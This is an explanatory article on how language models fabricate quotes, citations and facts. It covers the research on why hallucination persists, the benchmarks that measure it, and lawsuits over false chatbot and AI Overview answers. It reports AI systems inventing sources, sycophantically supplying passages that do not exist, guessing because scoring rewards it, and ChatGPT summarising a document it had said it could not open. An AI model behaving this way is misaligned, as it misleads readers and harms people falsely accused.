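# Fabricated quotes and citations from language models, and what happens when people act on them unchecked

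## How language models invent quotes and sources, and what it means to rely on them

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce fluent answers to almost any question, but some of those answers contain plausible facts, quotations or references that no source supports. Computer scientists usually call this hallucination, and a plainer word for it is fabrication. The harm comes mostly when somebody acts on a false answer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 Canadian case, a customer had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares after a death in the family, and bought tickets based on an answer that contradicted the airline's own policy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) recounts that the tribunal held the airline responsible even though the correct rule was elsewhere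 on the same website. Whatever technology ran the chatbot, the customer faced the same problem as anyone who asks a language model a question, because the answer looked correct and checking it meant looking somewhere else.

### How a model produces text

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word or a piece of a word; a model may receive the name DEEPSEEK, for instance, as D, EEP, SEE and K. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation on the longer text. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

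p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · … · p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

The software never consults a record of what is true during this loop. The 2026 article *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* describes two stages in which developers set the probabilities. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of existing text. In fine-tuning, or post-training, developers use human feedback to turn the predictor into a helpful assistant. This second stage has a side effect called sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user. So when someone asks for the passage in which an author makes a certain point, the model tends to supply one even if no such passage exists.

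*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when chatbots were asked about one of its authors, the computer scientist Adam Tauman Kalai. He and his three co-authors asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, 3 July (or 7 March, since it wrote "03-07"), 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn. They then asked three popular chatbots for the title of his dissertation. ChatGPT gave a title about boosting and online algorithms, with the year 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title, with Harvard and 2005, and Llama gave a third, with MIT and 2007. Kalai received his doctorate from Carnegie Mellon in 2001, with a thesis on probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning.

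All three invented titles could pass for those of real computer science theses. A next-token predictor learns to produce such titles well because thousands of them share a vocabulary and structure. Journal references follow an even stricter format of surnames, title, venue, volume and page numbers, while quotations have quotation marks, a "she said" and a tone that suits the speaker. These patterns recur throughout the training text, but the exact words of a particular reference or quotation may appear there once or never. Sometimes the result mixes real and false details. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, examined a reference to a paper on power systems whose listed authors had published together in 2020, but whose title, volume, issue and page numbers were all wrong.

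### Why some facts go wrong more than others

Kalai and his co-authors gave this difference between patterns and one-off facts a mathematical form. They start from an easier task than writing. A program sees a statement and has to sort it as valid or erroneous; half of the test statements come from true text and half are random picks from a set of plausible errors. Any language model can do this sorting, since one can read off the probability it gives to a statement and count the statement as valid if that probability exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. The theorem then ties the model's errors in writing to its errors in sorting:

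err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an erroneous statement, err_iiv is the share of test statements that it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities above the threshold depart from those of the training data. Pretraining tends to make δ small. Roughly, suppose many true statements fall below the threshold, so that the model sorts them as errors. Because δ is small, the model must still give the below-threshold statements about as much total probability as they have in the training data. Valid statements can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and errors make up the rest. For a birthday, with 364 wrong dates for each right one, that limit is 1/364.

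A second theorem covers facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. A pretrained model should fabricate answers about such facts at a rate of at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated how much of a population a sample had missed by counting the items that appeared only once. Country capitals appear constantly, and models rarely get them wrong. Both theorems hold even if the training data contains no false statements.

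References to papers fit this account less well than one might expect. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the later version of the work, notes that a published paper usually leaves many traces, such as a web page, a CV entry and citations in other papers. By the counting argument, references should therefore be fairly safe, yet they have been a prominent source of fabrication. The paper suggests that this is because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would. As for quotes, a famous line is like the capital of France, while a little-known person's remark in a local newspaper seems closer to the birthday example, since it may well appear in print only once.

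Fabrication is not mathematically inevitable for every system. Kalai and colleagues note that a program would never fabricate if it used only a fixed list of questions and answers and a calculator, and output "I don't know" to everything else. The bounds apply to models straight out of pretraining, so post-training could in principle remove the problem.

### Why guessing survives later training

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* attributes the persistence of hallucination to the way developers and researchers score models. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while abstaining scores zero, so a model tuned to such tests should always guess. Of ten influential benchmarks reviewed in the paper, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance and the tenth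 gave partial credit. The paper also compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. The older model would rank higher on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, even though it gave nearly three times as many wrong ones.

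A scoring rule can reverse the incentive to guess by deducting points for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses L points, a guess with probability p of being right has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive only when p exceeds L/(1 + L). Guessing is therefore worthwhile above 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3, and above 90% with a penalty of 9.

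Kalai and colleagues tested a simple way to reduce errors. They had each of four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) answer the 4,326 SimpleQA questions twice, and let the model abstain when its two answers disagreed. All four models made fewer errors, but their accuracy also fell; Gemini 3 Pro's dropped from 71% to 61%. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore reject the method, even though it raised all four models' scores when the scoring subtracted one point for each error. Gemini's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52.

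The experiment establishes that the incentive exists, but not how much of today's fabrication it causes. The claim that developers choose their models by such scores rests largely on the authors' word, although three of the four worked at OpenAI and were well placed to know. When the prompt stated a reward for abstaining equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points per error, the models abstained more often, but without the remedy all four still scored below zero, which is worse than if they had abstained on every question. A purely economic explanation does not easily account for this result.

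### What web search changes

Many chatbots now search the web, or a collection of documents, before they answer. The software adds the retrieved text to the model's input, and the model still generates its answer token by token. The references can then come from pages that exist, which greatly reduces fabrication. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) cites an earlier test in which a leading model without retrieval fabricated most of the papers it cited on biomedical questions, while a system with retrieval did not.

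The model still writes in the same way, though, and the retrieved page may not contain the answer. Fischer and colleagues also point to research in which models kept answering when the retrieved text was insufficient. Their own system, an assistant for searching a laboratory's papers, requires the part that reads papers to find a supporting sentence or abstain. To test it, they removed the papers that held the answers from the collection. On questions it had previously answered correctly, the system abstained in about nine cases out of ten with two of the underlying models and eight out of ten with a third. In the remaining cases it answered without the paper. Yet when they gave it 300 references to papers that do not exist, it never produced a false citation to its own collection.

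Kalai and colleagues point out that ordinary scoring still rewards guessing when a search fails to settle the question. The same presumably applies when a search finds a page that the model cannot open because of a paywall or a technical block. The model can often write a plausible summary from the headline and web address alone, and the summary then carries a genuine link to a page the model never read.

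### Three failures and the checks that expose them

A fabricated citation is a reference to a paper, case or article that does not exist. Ansari studied 100 of these in papers accepted in 2025 by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One credited "John Smith and Jane Doe" with an article on avatars in virtual environments in volume 32 of a real engineering journal, which never published it. Readers can check a reference by looking the work up in a library catalogue or scholarly database and comparing its title, authors, venue and DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers assign to an article) with those in the reference. A working link is not proof that the cited work exists. Another reference in Ansari's collection named a paper on "few-shot learning" and gave a valid identifier on a preprint server, but the link opened a real paper with a different title and authors. An entry in someone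 else's bibliography is not proof either, since Ansari traced one fabricated citation to an early version of a different paper that contained the same error.

Software can do part of the work of checking references. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five free tools on 104 references, 33 of them faulty. The most sensitive tool, RefChecker, caught 32 of the 33 but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound references. HalluCiteChecker flagged only 20 sound references but missed 15 faulty ones. Given these error rates, a person still has to check whatever the tool flags.

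A fabricated quote attributes exact words to a person who never said or wrote them, or to a text that doesn't contain them. For example, a chatbot might summarize the argument of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* in one sentence, put it in quotation marks and attribute it to Kalai. The summary may be accurate, but Kalai never wrote that sentence. A catalogue search won't reveal the error, because the paper exists. The reader has to search the text for the exact words or, for a spoken remark, check the recording or ask the speaker.

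An unsupported citation refers to a real source that does not support the claim it is cited for. For example, a report might say that web search has ended fabrication and link to the same paper, which argues that search is not a complete solution. There may be no quotation to look for, so only reading the relevant passage exposes the error. That takes longer than the other checks and sometimes needs expertise. Fischer and colleagues credit a recent checking system, CiteTracer, with separating the question of whether a source exists from the question of whether it supports the claim. Readers who have confirmed that a source exists can easily think they have finished checking it.

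### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, uses a benchmark of factual questions in fields such as law, health and business to measure guessing. The current edition, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, gives a "hallucination rate" of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, both at high effort. The firm's late-October post *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* gave a rate of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and its November post *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* gave 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

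These percentages are easy to misread. A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. The firm divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions that the model did not get right, which includes wrong answers, partial answers and refusals:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partial + not attempted)

Questions that the model answered correctly do not enter the calculation. To see what difference this makes, one can combine the rate with the benchmark's net score, which rewards right answers, penalizes wrong ones and ignores refusals. Claude Opus 5.5 has a net score of 48 and Gemini 4 Carbon 54. If the score is simply the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale implies, the two models come out roughly like this:

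| Out of 100 questions | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 65 | 59 |
| Wrong | 17 | 5 |
| Partial or declined | 17 | 37 |
| Hallucination rate | 50% | 11% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers | 21% | 7% |

Claude answers more questions correctly than Gemini but also gives more wrong answers. The last row matters most to someone who has just received a definite answer, and Claude's figure there is less than half the published rate. That figure comes from a deliberately hard test of recall, from which the firm had removed questions that had become too easy, so it is not an estimate of how often a chatbot errs in everyday use.

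The rates also depend heavily on how developers train their models to handle uncertainty. On the first edition of the test, in November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 48%, according to the news report *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*. Google's rate has since fallen to 11%, while Anthropic's has hardly changed. The test questions have also changed, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but new questions alone are unlikely to explain such a large fall.

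### Skepticism, verification and reliance

The effect of a wrong answer depends on how the reader responds to it. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin divide that response into steps that researchers often treat as one. Skepticism means recognizing that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification means checking it against another source, whether or not the check finds the error. Reliance means letting the answer affect a decision.

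Readers may doubt an answer because something in it looks odd, such as a contradiction or an author called Jane Doe. They may also distrust a certain kind of content, such as a citation or a medical dose, however good it looks, because they know it goes wrong more often or matters more. Fluent fabrications contain few oddities for readers to notice. People with a task to finish are also seldom inclined to judge whether each statement is true, and Blanchard and colleagues note that people rarely do so in ordinary cooperative conversation unless something prompts them.

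A person can manage one step and fail at the next. An airline customer may doubt what the chatbot says about refunds but buy the ticket without checking, because the fare is about to go up. A student may check a reference by clicking on it, see a real paper open and not notice that the title is different. Somebody else may find the mistake but leave the sentence in, with a deadline an hour away. A reader who distrusts chatbots on principle may reject an answer without checking it, and be right or wrong by luck.

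Nearly all the studies that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed measured reliance, and far fewer measured skepticism or verification directly. People who follow a false answer in an experiment may never have doubted it, may have doubted it but been too busy to check, or may have checked badly. Measuring reliance alone does not distinguish these cases. Each would need a different remedy, which may be one reason why general warnings that AI can make mistakes have had weak and mixed effects.

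Overreliance is accepting an AI answer that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one that is right. Customers overrelied when they cancelled with the solar contractor Wolf River Electric because of a false AI-written summary in Google's search results. Both terms depend only on the outcome, however careful the person was, so someone who checks diligently but misses the error has still overrelied, while someone who accepts a correct answer without checking it has not.

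Always accepting or always rejecting a model's answers can't prevent both overreliance and underreliance. At the table's rates, a user who accepted 100 definite answers from each model would have 21 cases of overreliance with Claude and 7 with Gemini. Rejecting them all would produce 79 and 93 cases of underreliance. Checking can reduce both, but it takes time. If a check takes five minutes and always finds the error, and an undetected error wastes an hour, checking an answer from Claude saves about 13 minutes on average, which is more than the check takes. Checking one from Gemini saves about four, so a sensible person might skip it. A lawyer who risks a court sanction over an invented case could lose far more than an hour, so checking is worthwhile with either model.

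## A solar contractor whose customers cancelled after reading an AI summary

A lawyer who files an invented case suffers for the mistake personally, but when a customer drops a company because of a false AI answer, the company suffers most of the harm. Wolf River Electric, a solar contractor in Isanti, Minnesota, alleges that it lost customers this way in 2024 and 2025 and is suing Google for defamation. Justin Nielsen founded the firm with three friends in 2014 and helped make it the state's largest solar contractor, according to Ken Bensinger's Spanish-language news report *Si la IA difama a alguien, ¿quién es el responsable?*

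### What Google showed

According to Wolf River Electric's *Summons* (2025), the filing that opened the case, employees discovered around 2 September 2024 that Google was telling people the Minnesota attorney general was suing the firm for breaking several laws. The attorney general had never sued the firm.

The exhibits do not include the wording that employees saw in September. The complaint quotes a detailed AI Overview, the AI-written summary that Google shows above its search results, but the screenshot of it dates from 5 March 2025 and links to a newspaper article from November 2024. The quoted overview began with "According to recent news reports" and described a current lawsuit that alleged deceptive sales practices, including misleading customers about savings and tricking homeowners into contracts with hidden fees. Its "key points" about the supposed lawsuit included claims that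 salespeople promised electricity bills would stop and that installers connected panels badly.

Google's AI summaries described different lawsuits depending on the search phrase. In the exhibits that Wolf River Electric filed, a search for "wolf river electric lawsuit update today" returned a summary of a case from April 2022 that was "still ongoing", and a search for "wolf river electric sued by attorney general" returned one of a case from March 2024. Adding "minnesota settlement" produced a summary describing court-approved settlements that had returned over $300,000 to consumers. Each summary fitted the assumption in the search phrase, much as a chatbot asked for a passage tends to supply one. That may be part of the cause, though Google did not explain in its court filing how the errors arose. Anyone who ran two of these searches could have noticed that the dates differed.

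When someone typed the firm's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "lawsuit", "lawsuit reddit" or "lawsuit minnesota settlement". A homeowner who only wanted the firm's phone number could therefore end up reading about a court case.

### What a customer would have found behind the links

The summaries linked to real pages. The *Star Tribune*, a Minnesota newspaper, had published an article headlined "Minnesota homeowners say they were hit with huge hidden fees when going solar". It reported that Attorney General Keith Ellison was suing four solar lenders, accusing them of concealing and improperly charging $35 million in fees. Wolf River makes no loans and was not one of the four. The article did mention Wolf River, and the excerpt Google displayed was about a man who contacted the firm because it advertised heavily on his favorite radio station.

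This link was the most likely to mislead. A hurried reader would have found Wolf River, hidden fees and a lawsuit by the attorney general in a single article, and could easily have taken that as confirmation. Wolf River's lawyer at first understated what the article contained. The original complaint says the article has nothing about customers who felt misinformed about the total cost, which is hard to reconcile with the headline. The amended complaint of May 2025 narrows the claim to customers misinformed "by Wolf River".

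One link led to a page on Angie's List, a site for reviews of tradespeople, where a customer said Wolf River had damaged a new roof in October 2022. Another led to a January 2024 review on the website of the Better Business Bureau, which collects complaints about companies. Both pages were about the right firm and may have described real grievances, but according to the legal complaint, neither mentioned a suit by the attorney general.

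The attorney general announced a lawsuit over deceptive solar sales in a press release on 26 April 2022. The release listed ten parties, and Wolf River was not among them. A KROC radio article from the same day named the sales companies as Brio Energy, Bello Solar Energy, Avolta Power and Sunny Solar Utah, and did not mention Wolf River either. The AI Overview attributed to Wolf River several practices that these other companies were accused of. The settlement money also came from other companies. In May 2023 Ellison announced that Avolta Power and several others would pay $310,000 in restitution.

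The cited pages were real but did not support the claims, so confirming that they existed would not have exposed the error. A one-minute search of the press release for "Wolf River" would have found no match, although one press release cannot rule out a different lawsuit. A call to the attorney general's office, whose phone number some of the summaries gave for reporting solar companies, could have settled the question. A clue also appeared below the AI Overview, where Google listed the *Star Tribune* article again with a description of the suit as one against "four prominent solar lending companies".

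Another result was a Reddit discussion in which a commenter wrongly said that the attorney general was suing Wolf River over deceptive contracts. The firm dates the comment to 27 February 2025 and blames Google for it, but does not explain in its complaint how it knows where the commenter got the idea. A customer looking for a second source would have found what looked like independent confirmation from a person.

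Google attached a warning that read "Generative AI is experimental. For legal advice, consult a professional." According to the complaint, readers could see it only after clicking "Show more".

### The cancellations

Bensinger reports that sales staff noticed an unusual rise in cancelled contracts in late 2024. When they asked former customers why, the customers said they had read in Google search results about a settlement with the attorney general over deceptive sales. Managers ran the searches themselves and found the same claims. They tried to get the errors corrected through Google's reporting tools, failed, and decided to sue.

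The complaint describes individual losses only from March 2025:

| Date | Customer | Reason given | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Buyer of a 32-panel system | Lawsuits that came up when he "Googled" the firm | $39,680 |
| 4 March | Prospective buyer with a proposal | Had read online that the attorney general was suing | $26,400 |
| 5 March | Buyer of a 104-panel system | Google's statements about savings, sales pressure and hidden fees | $150,000 |
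| 11 March | Nonprofit with a solar and a lighting project | "Several lawsuits in the last year" | $174,044 |

Together these come to about $390,000. The buyer of the 104-panel system contacted the firm about the accusations first. Wolf River's chief executive replied that they were false, but the customer cancelled anyway. Asking the accused company is a weak check, because an honest firm and a dishonest one would both deny the charge. Nielsen told Bensinger that customers who have seen a warning sign like this are almost impossible to win back. A Utah man suing over a different AI Overview alleges that many people refused to hear his denial, or heard it and believed Google, according to the complaint quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (2026).

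On 5 March, another customer sent a sales representative a screenshot of the AI Overview and expressed concern. The complaint does not record whether that customer cancelled. It also alleges that competitors were repeating the false claims to the public, and that several customers had complained to the attorney general because Google directed them to. Some of the summaries did recommend this, but the customers may also have had other reasons to complain.

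Wolf River claims damages far larger than its itemized losses. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) quotes a letter, delivered to Google with the complaint, that puts the firm's damages for 2024 alone at $24.7 million. By June 2025 the firm had raised its estimate to between $110 million and $210 million. It also wants the court to declare that Google must remove the statements.

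### Google's answer and the state of the evidence

Google replied in April 2025 with a short formal answer that denied every allegation it did not expressly admit. Regarding the AI Overviews, it said the contents of the documents "speak for themselves", and it said it lacked the information to admit or deny the accounts of lost customers. Its defenses include the First Amendment and Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for material that others provide. Wolf River responds to the Section 230 defense that nobody else provided the statements, because Google's software composed them. Google also argues that the firm failed to limit its own losses. Both Bensinger's account of the failed corrections and the six months between the discovery and the lawsuit are relevant to that argument.

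The best-documented part of the case is that the summaries were false, since anyone can compare the screenshots with the pages they link to. The losses are less certain. All the itemized cancellations fall within nine days, just as the firm was preparing its lawsuit, probably because it had only then begun to record customers' reasons in detail. The complaint does not identify any individual contract lost in 2024, the year for which the firm claims $24.7 million. The sums in the table are also prices rather than profits, since Wolf River would have had to buy the panels and pay the installers.

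It also isn't always clear what drove a customer away. The man who "Googled" the firm may have seen an AI Overview, the Reddit comment or only the word "lawsuit" suggested in the search box. According to Google's help page, autocomplete suggestions reflect real searches, so other people were already looking for a Wolf River lawsuit. They may have been reacting to the AI Overview or to a rumor that started elsewhere. Prospective buyers would also have seen real reviews, which ranged from 2.2 stars out of 5 on Yelp to 4.5 on the solar marketplace EnergySage.

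The true loss is hard to estimate because some customers left without giving a reason. Some of them must have left over price or a bad review, and others may have believed the AI Overview and seen no point in discussing it. Comparing Wolf River's cancellations before and after September 2024 with those of other Minnesota installers would help separate the two groups, but the complaint does not include that comparison.

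As of December 2026, the only known ruling in the suit was on which court should hear it, and no trial or settlement had been reported. In May 2025 the firm added its four top officers as plaintiffs, because AI Overviews had also described each of them as a target of the attorney general. Google moved the case to federal court in June, but Judge Jeffrey Bryan sent it back to Minnesota state court on 9 January 2026 because Google had missed the deadline. It had 30 days to move the case after learning how much money was at stake, and it had received the letter demanding $24.7 million in March. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, the case is stronger than some earlier AI defamation suits because the firm can point to specific lost business and does not appear to be a public figure.

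### A cancelled concert in Nova Scotia

The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac learned of a false AI Overview about him in December 2025, when the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community in Nova Scotia, confronted him with it and cancelled his concert. According to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*, he alleges that the summary said he had been convicted of sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm. It also said he was on the national sex offender registry. The Daily Beast's *Fiddler Sues Google After A.I. Wrongly Calls Him a Sex Offender* reports that local people had drawn attention to the summary, and MacIsaac later said he was afraid to go on stage.

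The First Nation apologized publicly. In February 2026 MacIsaac sued Google in Ontario for at least $1.5 million. A Google spokesperson had said in December that AI Overviews change frequently and that the company uses cases where they misread web content to improve its systems. The summary about MacIsaac no longer appears. As with Wolf River, no court has tested the allegations, although the First Nation's apology makes it easier to believe that the summary caused the cancellation.

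### Who pays for the missing check

The concert organizer and the solar customers had similar reasons not to investigate. A community takes a serious risk if it lets a convicted sex offender perform, and it can usually book someone else. A homeowner can likewise get another quote. Even a reader who suspects that the summary is wrong may sensibly decide that checking is not worth the trouble.

Suppose a homeowner has a $40,000 quote from one contractor and an equally good quote from a rival for $500 more. An AI summary accuses the cheaper firm of fraud, and one in five such accusations is false. Walking away without checking costs the homeowner $100 on average, a fifth of the $500 difference. Many people would pay that to avoid an afternoon of reading press releases and waiting on the phone. But if the contractor would have earned $5,000 from the job, the same decision costs it $1,000 on average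 through false accusations. These figures are invented, but the imbalance does not depend on their exact size. A check can be worth making when both parties' losses are counted, but not worth the time of the homeowner, who alone decides whether to make it.

The imbalance has limits. A nonprofit that abandons a $174,000 project has to start again with another contractor, and the First Nation lost a concert and had to apologize. The rival that wins the homeowner's contract gains much of what the accused firm loses, so the economy as a whole is harmed less than that firm is. The prospect of winning such contracts gives rivals a motive to pass the accusation on.

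Readers are also unlikely to learn from this kind of mistake, because ordinary experience corrects false praise much more reliably than false accusations. The Air Canada customer discovered the chatbot's error when the airline would not honor the answer. Somebody who hires a bad roofer because of a glowing AI summary will find out when the roof leaks, and may trust the next summary less. But a homeowner who turns down a good contractor never sees the work the contractor would have done. The rival's panels produce electricity, and the homeowner may even feel grateful for the warning.

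The MacIsaac error was discovered because the organizer told him why it was cancelling, and Wolf River learned why its customers were cancelling because its sales staff asked. The person or business accused has the strongest motive to investigate and usually knows at once whether the accusation is true, but can do nothing until somebody mentions it.

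## Court rulings on whether the reader should have checked

When a false answer does damage, the company behind the software often replies that it had warned the reader, or that the correct information was one click away. Courts in Canada, the United States and Germany considered this defense in four cases between 2024 and 2026. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the person who read the false answer lost money. *Walters v. OpenAI*, *Starbuck v. Google* and a Munich case about AI Overviews concern defamation, in which a false answer harms the person it describes rather than the reader.

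### A customer misled by an airline's own chatbot

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the site's chatbot answered that people who had already travelled could still apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after the trip. Moffatt paid $794.98 to fly out and $845.38 to fly back, applied for the reduced fare within days, and argued with the airline by email through the winter.

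The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly gave inaccurate information, and that a customer who reasonably relied on it lost money as a result. Whether the customer should have checked comes down to the word "reasonably". The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, found the reliance reasonable. Air Canada had not explained why anybody should trust its bereavement page more than its chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He also rejected what he took to be the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Moffatt received $650.88 in damages, and $812.02 with interest and fees. (Two slips of $10 in the tribunal's own arithmetic made the damages $20 too low.)

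Moffatt did do some checking. By Moffatt's account, an airline employee said by phone on the day of the first booking that the discounted fare would be about $380 each way. There is no evidence that the employee mentioned when customers had to apply, so the call confirmed that the discount existed but did not correct the error.

The decision carries little weight as precedent. The law academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision that analyzes the problem rather superficially. Air Canada also defended itself poorly, relying on contract terms it didn't produce. It didn't explain how the chatbot worked either, so it isn't certain that a language model wrote the answer. Rivers discussed no warning about errors, so the case is about the link. His reasoning on that point is persuasive, because an airline is the best available authority on its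 own refunds, and a customer who asks the airline has already consulted the right source.

### A journalist who did not believe ChatGPT

Frederick Riehl had far more reason for doubt than Moffatt. He wrote for AmmoLand.com and was researching a lawsuit by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, against Washington state's attorney general. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) recounts that he already had a press release and a copy of the complaint. When he pasted passages from the complaint into ChatGPT, it summarized them accurately. When he gave it a link to the document, it replied that it could not open links. After he tried repeatedly, it produced a summary anyway, which described the lawsuit as accusing the radio host Mark Walters of embezzling money as the foundation's treasurer. The lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl, who sat on the foundation's board,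 found within 90 minutes that the accusation was false.

Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia. On 19 May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the undisputed evidence cannot support the claim. She gave three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

The judge's first reason was that the answer had no defamatory meaning. Under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as describing actual facts, and the judge applied this test to a reasonable reader in Riehl's position. Riehl had seen messages from ChatGPT saying that it could not open the link and that its knowledge cutoff was before the lawsuit began. OpenAI's terms of use included a warning about errors, and Riehl knew from experience that the chatbot sometimes produced fiction. The judge concluded that a reasonable reader in his position would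 not have believed the accusation without trying to verify it. She also found that Riehl himself had not believed it.

The second ground was that Walters had not shown negligence, the minimum level of fault he had to prove. He offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and he did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company led the industry in reducing errors. He argued instead that releasing ChatGPT at all was negligent because OpenAI knew it made things up. The judge answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every mistake however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence.

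Because the judge considered Walters a public figure on gun rights, he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or was aware that it was probably circulating a falsehood. Walters argued that OpenAI's own warnings showed this awareness. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes his argument that it was hard to imagine a defendant showing more awareness that it was circulating false information. The judge instead treated the warnings as evidence of care. That seems right on actual malice, since a newspaper that prints corrections every week knows that some of tomorrow's articles will contain errors, but not which ones.

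The third ground was damages. Walters admitted under oath that the answer had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can claim punitive damages.

Riehl's doubt weakened the claim in two ways. An accusation does not harm someone's reputation if the only person who reads it disbelieves it. That point is hard to dispute, but the judge also used Riehl's knowledge to describe the reasonable reader, and that reasoning is harder to apply to other cases. Riehl sat on the board of the organization he was asking about and had the correct document open, which is true of few readers. Wolf River Electric's customers had neither advantage, and the AI Overview they read linked to real news articles.

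Lambert (2025) notes in *Defamation in the AI Age* that the ruling comes from one trial court and rests on facts that are unlikely to recur. It does not settle what happens when many people receive an answer, when somebody believes it, or when the victim has already told the company about the error. The law professor Eric Goldman was critical of the lawsuit, but he wrote on his blog, in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, that if disclaimers like OpenAI's are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is no point in bringing such cases. He was also wary of judging OpenAI by industry practice, because OpenAI is large enough to set that practice.

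### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A year later a German regional court took nearly the opposite view on whether the reader should have checked. The plaintiffs were a Munich publishing house with twelve imprints and one of its subsidiaries. When someone typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, autocomplete suggested adding the German word for a scam. The ruling (LG München I, 2026) reproduces the AI Overviews that this search produced in January 2026. One began with "Yes" and stated that the shop was known for dubious business practices. It described subscription traps and frequent changes of name, and advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. The first source it cited, a law firm's warning about a different company, did not mention the publishers, so this was an unsupported citation.

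The publishers' lawyers emailed a complaint to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it could not process complaints sent to that address, so the lawyers used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. By the April hearing, the overview had changed and expressly warned readers not to confuse the shop with the dubious company.

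German law distinguishes between someone who directly violates another's rights and someone who only contributes to the violation. A court can order a direct violator to stop even if nobody was at fault. Search engines normally count as contributors, who need to act only after learning of an obvious violation. Google argued that it was only a contributor because an AI Overview merely displays other people's information. The court disagreed in its judgment of 28 May 2026 and treated the summary as Google's own statement.

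The court's main reason was that the accusations went beyond the sources, since none of the linked pages connected the publishers with the companies named in the overview. The software had also answered the search in its own words and arranged the material under its own headings, including a list of advice. Only Google controls the algorithms that do this. The court added that Google could compare a summary with the pages behind it, whereas a search engine can't investigate whether every page it lists is true. Requiring Google to act only on obvious violations would also leave a gap in victims' protection, the court said. They could not sue the owners of the linked websites, who had never made the accusation, and Google could ignore any falsehood that took some effort to recognize.

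Google argued at the hearing that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court held that even if both were true, the possibility of disproving a statement by further research does not normally excuse whoever made it. It relied on earlier German cases about "front-page readers", people who see a newspaper's headline and never open the paper. Under those cases, a publisher is responsible for a headline that makes a complete claim by itself, even if the article inside corrects it. The court found that an AI Overview also makes a complete claim by itself, and that users ordinarily had no reason to check this one because it contained no hint that it might be unreliable. The judges added that a summary would lose much of its use if everyone had to open all the links before believing it.

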